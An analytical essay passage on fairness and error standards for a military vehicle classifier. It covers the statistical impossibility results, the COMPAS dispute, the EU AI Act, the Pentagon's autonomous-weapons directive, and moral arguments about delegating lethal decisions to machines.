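The driver of an unarmoured vehicle is four times as likely to set off a false alarm in the river district as in the hills. This isn't an accident of the example. With base rate b, sensitivity s and precision v, the system correctly reports a share sb of all vehicles. These are a share v of its alarms, so the total number of alarms is sb/v and the false ones are sb(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the unarmoured share, 1 − b, gives

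false positive rate = s × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v.

The false positive rate is 0.8 × 1 × 0.25, or 20 per cent, for the river district and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5 per cent, for the hill district. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. If two groups have different base rates and a system has the same sensitivity and precision for both, its false positive rates must differ between them, unless it never raises a false alarm or never detects a true case.

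Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions that all sound fair. The scores should be calibrated within each group, armoured vehicles should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unarmoured ones. Call these two averages y and x. In a calibrated group the average of all the scores equals the base rate, so

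b × y + (1 − b) × x = b, which means x = (1 − y) × b / (1 − b).

In the river district, x must equal 1 − y. In the hill district, it must equal a quarter of 1 − y. Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model is perfect. Any imperfect model will fail at least one of the three conditions when groups have different base rates, however much data it had.

### Which equality matters?

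These results grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American courts for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, the program had given higher-risk ratings to about 45 per cent of the black defendants who did not go on to reoffend, and to about 24 per cent of the white defendants who did not. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

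ProPublica's view is that false positive rates should be equal across groups, because someone who will not reoffend, or who is driving a bus, has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than anybody else in that position. The company's view is that a judge or an analyst should be able to respond to the same score in the same way without asking which group the case belongs to. A third view is that the people who depend on the system should get equal protection, which requires equal sensitivity. Others would apply one threshold to calibrated scores everywhere, because that minimises the total cost, and accept whatever differences result.

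Headquarters could equalise the false positive rates by raising the threshold in the river district until the rate there fell to 5 per cent. If the scores of armoured and unarmoured vehicles follow bell curves of the same width, sensitivity would fall from 80 to about 52 per cent. For every 1,000 vehicles, there would be 75 fewer false alarms and about 142 more missed tanks.

For the firing unit, which counts a false alarm as 99 times as bad as a miss, this change would cut the total cost from 10,000 to about 2,700. The original threshold was much too low for that use anyway. For the convoy, which weighs the errors the other way round, the cost would rise from 10,000 to about 24,000. Equal false positive rates would also do little for the people in the unarmoured vehicles, because a false warning only makes a convoy turn round.

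The case for each kind of equality therefore depends on who suffers from which error. When a false alarm can kill a driver, it seems right to give most weight to the false positive rate, and to lower it everywhere before worrying about small differences between places. When the system warns convoys, its errors mainly endanger the crews, and crews in the hills have as good a claim to a warning as crews by the river.

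The base rates are also open to dispute. The Florida data recorded new charges rather than new crimes, and the number of charges depends partly on where the police look. If analysts labelled doubtful vehicles "armoured" more readily in the river district because they expected tanks there, the district's base rate would be too high, and so would its measured precision.

### Serving the operator and everyone else

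All of these calculations used costs that headquarters or the firing unit had chosen. A system that follows them faithfully has what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, meaning that it does what its operator wants. They contrast this with social alignment, where a system's goals fit the broader goals of society and take account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a social network's recommendation model keeps users engaged, as its developer intended, but also harms other people by increasing political polarisation, and the developer leaves it running.

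The convoy's warnings could have the same effect. Suppose the detour goes through a village, where the convoy blocks the road and may draw enemy fire. Headquarters counts each detour as a cost of 1. If the villagers' losses add 4, the threshold that minimises the total cost rises from 0.01 to about 0.05. A vehicle with a score of 0.02 should then not trigger a warning, although the convoy would want one if only its own costs counted. Better calibration can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides accept that the probability is 0.02.

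Korinek and Balwit don't think anyone can calculate the ideal balance of everybody's interests in practice. They propose using the more limited set of outcomes that a society can agree to rank, and enforcing the result through social norms, laws, markets and the design of the technology. Most of these means of enforcement are weak in war. Civilians on the other side can't vote for the army's government or refuse to buy its classifier, so they depend heavily on the law of war and on the army's willingness to follow it.

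### Matching human performance

An army that has decided whose errors count must still decide how many errors to tolerate. A common proposal is that the system should be at least as reliable as the people it replaces.

*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that the comparison should instead be between people using the autonomous weapon and people using a conventional one. No weapon has one level of reliability for every place and every user. How often a rifle jams, for example, depends on whether the soldier is in a forest or a sandy desert, and on whether the soldier keeps sand out of it. Anti-radiation missiles generally home in on the strongest radio source in view and can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. They are predictable, and a commander who fires one where both are present is to blame for the result.

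For the vehicle classifier, this would mean a trial with two sets of trained crews, one with the system and one without, on similar roads and under the same rules of engagement. The MASAI trial of breast screening compared procedures in this way. But even a fair trial of this kind would not account for the number of decisions. If the system halved the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent but raised the number of targets from 100 to 5,000 a day, the number of wrong targets would rise from 2 to 50 a day.

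Machine errors also tend to repeat. A gunner who mistakes a certain type of ambulance for a troop carrier is a danger mainly in one place, and a colleague may notice the mistake. If a model makes the same mistake and the army installs it on every aircraft, the whole fleet will be prone to it at the same time.

The philosopher Linda Eggert argues on moral grounds that human performance is too low a standard. Soldiers who kill innocent people are often partly excused because they acted under threat or couldn't find out the truth. A machine can't have such an excuse, so Eggert concludes that the rules for autonomous weapons should be considerably stricter than those for human soldiers. This seems right at least for the developers, who choose the threshold in safety and have months to think about it.

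### A maximum error rate

A fixed limit, such as one false alarm per 10,000 unarmoured vehicles, doesn't depend on how badly people perform. Anyone can check a test result against it, and a supplier can't easily reinterpret it after an accident.

The limit still needs a careful definition. This rate produces one false alarm every five days on a road with 2,000 unarmoured vehicles a day, but 20 a day in a city with 200,000. The supplier would also have to support the claim with the long error-free test that the rule of three requires, and repeat the test whenever conditions changed.

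The same error rate can also carry very different risks. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a method from climate research that assesses risk by considering the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what people can do to reduce the harm. A misdirected strike is more dangerous with a cluster munition than with a small warhead. It is also more dangerous for someone who can't leave the area or who relies on medical equipment, and less dangerous if an operator can still cancel the attack. Under this approach, a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do almost no damage.

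Blanchard and colleagues would combine the size of a risk with how much risk a community will accept, while also considering the quality of the evidence. They mention a British principle that sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and requires people to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. They want a forum of many interested parties to set the limits for autonomous weapons, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the community when the question is international. An army and the people it might bomb will probably accept different levels of risk.

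### Justifying the risk that remains

A third approach is to judge whether someone can justify the risk left after every reasonable precaution, rather than set a universal number. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues give the fullest recent version in *Acceptable Misalignment* (October 2026). They write about robots that keep learning after deployment, whose designers can't know in advance what they will learn. They argue that such robots can't be fully aligned with human values, and that designers should instead work out when the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

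Their answer is that the remaining risk must meet three conditions. It must be limited, taking into account how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it could reach, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether small harms could add up. It must be justified to the public, including the people who bear it. And people must be able to change their assessment of it later. A playground illustrates all three. Children will sometimes fall, so the builders limit the height of the equipment and soften the ground. They should also ask which children are most exposed. When hotter summers make metal slides burn children, somebody has to reassess equipment that used to be safe.

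A classifier that doesn't change after training is much easier to predict than a learning robot, but the conditions carry over well. The firing unit could limit the harm by using the system only on roads closed to civilians. It could also name an officer authorised to switch the system off if, for example, a workshop starts fitting steel plates to ordinary lorries.

The condition of justification is harder to meet. Van Lier and colleagues stress that people may put up with a technology only because they lack information or alternatives, so their acceptance doesn't make the risk ethically acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. Bus passengers in a war zone usually have no say and little prospect of compensation. An army might still have a good justification, such as that every other available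 weapon would kill more passengers, but it would be giving it on behalf of people who had no chance to reply.

Flexibility is also a weakness, because an organisation that wants to use a system will find it easier to write a justification than to pass a test with a fixed limit. It seems best to set a maximum error rate that no justification can override, compare crews to find out whether the system helps, and apply the three conditions to decide whether to use it in a particular place.

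### What European law and Pentagon policy require

Current rules mostly set no numerical targets. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers' instructions must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and attempted manipulation. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

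The article doesn't say what level is appropriate or which measure to use. The provider's choice of measure matters a great deal, since a system that never raises an alarm can still score well on plain accuracy. Article 9 of the Act also requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but as van Lier and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't fully settle the principles for making that judgement. Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps.

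As of late 2026, Article 15 is law, but providers don't have to comply with it yet because an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A classifier for diabetic eye disease would normally fall into the second group. The Act doesn't cover systems that serve only military purposes, so neither the firing unit nor its supplier would have to follow Article 15.

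The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. Senior officials must approve most new types of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields them.

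The directive sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define how much human judgement is appropriate. Developers propose the tests, senior officials decide whether the results are good enough, and commanders choose where and when to use the weapon. The Pentagon's deputy head can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can revise it without a vote in Congress, so a supplier should check which version is in force before relying on its terms.

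| | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk civilian systems | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons of the US military |
| Standard | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "Appropriate" human judgement, with realistic testing |
| Numerical limit on errors | None | None |
| Who fills the gap | The provider, with help from technical standards | Developers, senior officials and commanders |

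### Should the system decide at all?

An army that had settled all these questions could connect the classifier directly to a weapon. Eggert argues that the army would still have a moral reason not to, even if the weapon did less harm than soldiers. Her argument concerns cases where narrow AI decides whether to harm someone and whom to harm, so it doesn't apply to the convoy's warnings or to a firing unit whose analyst really makes the decision.

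Eggert starts from the right not to be harmed, which people have unless they have done something to lose it. Anyone who harms them without justification breaches a duty, but a machine has no duties in the usual sense. If a machine kills the passengers on a bus, and nobody can trace the error to a particular person's breach of duty, it is hard to explain how anyone wronged the passengers.

She finds three answers unsatisfactory. The first is to treat the deaths as bad luck, like a lightning strike, but that ignores the passengers' rights. The second is to say, as the philosopher Judith Thomson did, that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Critics object that a falling boulder or a charging tiger would then violate people's rights too. The third is for developers to program the weapon to behave as if it had duties, but it would then be following rules without understanding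 that anything was at stake.

Eggert argues that the machine lacks moral receptiveness, which is the ability to recognise the moral features of a situation, to reason about them when they conflict or are new, and to care about getting the decision right. She thinks we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing. For the same reason, we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a judge. She sees no need for moral receptiveness in a machine that sorts recycling, however.

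One argument for using an autonomous system is that fewer errors save lives. Suppose crews deciding for themselves hit civilians in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, and an autonomous system would do so in 5. An army that kept its crews would hit civilians in 15 more of every 1,000 attacks so that a human could make each decision. Most of those civilians would presumably prefer to survive, regardless of whether the machine understood what it was deciding.

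Eggert takes this reply seriously and discusses it mainly in connection with accountability, since a machine can't apologise or accept punishment. She thinks it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer a world with more harm just to have somebody to hold responsible, and says preventing rights violations should come first. Compensation doesn't always require a guilty person, since an army could agree beforehand to pay for any harm its system does. So she presents the lack of moral receptiveness as one reason against delegation, which other reasons may outweigh, and leaves open how much it should count.

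The reply also depends on facts that are hard to establish. If automation lets the army make 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, a system that errs 5 times in 1,000 will hit civilians 25 times, compared with 20 for the crews. Automation may also change who dies. Eggert makes this point about driverless cars, which could save many people from drunk or tired drivers but kill a few who would otherwise have been safe. The people who bear the new risk may therefore not be the ones who benefit, though this doesn't seem a strong reason to accept more deaths in total.

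A different reply is that people make the moral judgement beforehand, when they choose the class, the threshold, the place and the time. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* gives the example of a system used to clear an enemy trench, limited to a small area and a short period. Using it arguably requires no more judgement during the attack than shelling the same trench would. This reply is good when the commander knows that everyone in the area is a lawful target and will remain one. But soldiers in a trench may surrender, and the attack then requires a judgement that nobody has made.

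Eggert suggests that rules based on the rights of possible victims, such as "never kill civilians", might avoid some puzzles about what a machine intends. A weapon can follow that rule only if it can tell who is a civilian, which an image often doesn't show. The case for delegation is therefore much stronger for recognising armour than for deciding whether a particular armoured vehicle is a lawful target. An army could let the classifier recognise armour and still require a person to make that decision, provided the person has the time, the evidence and the authority to refuse.
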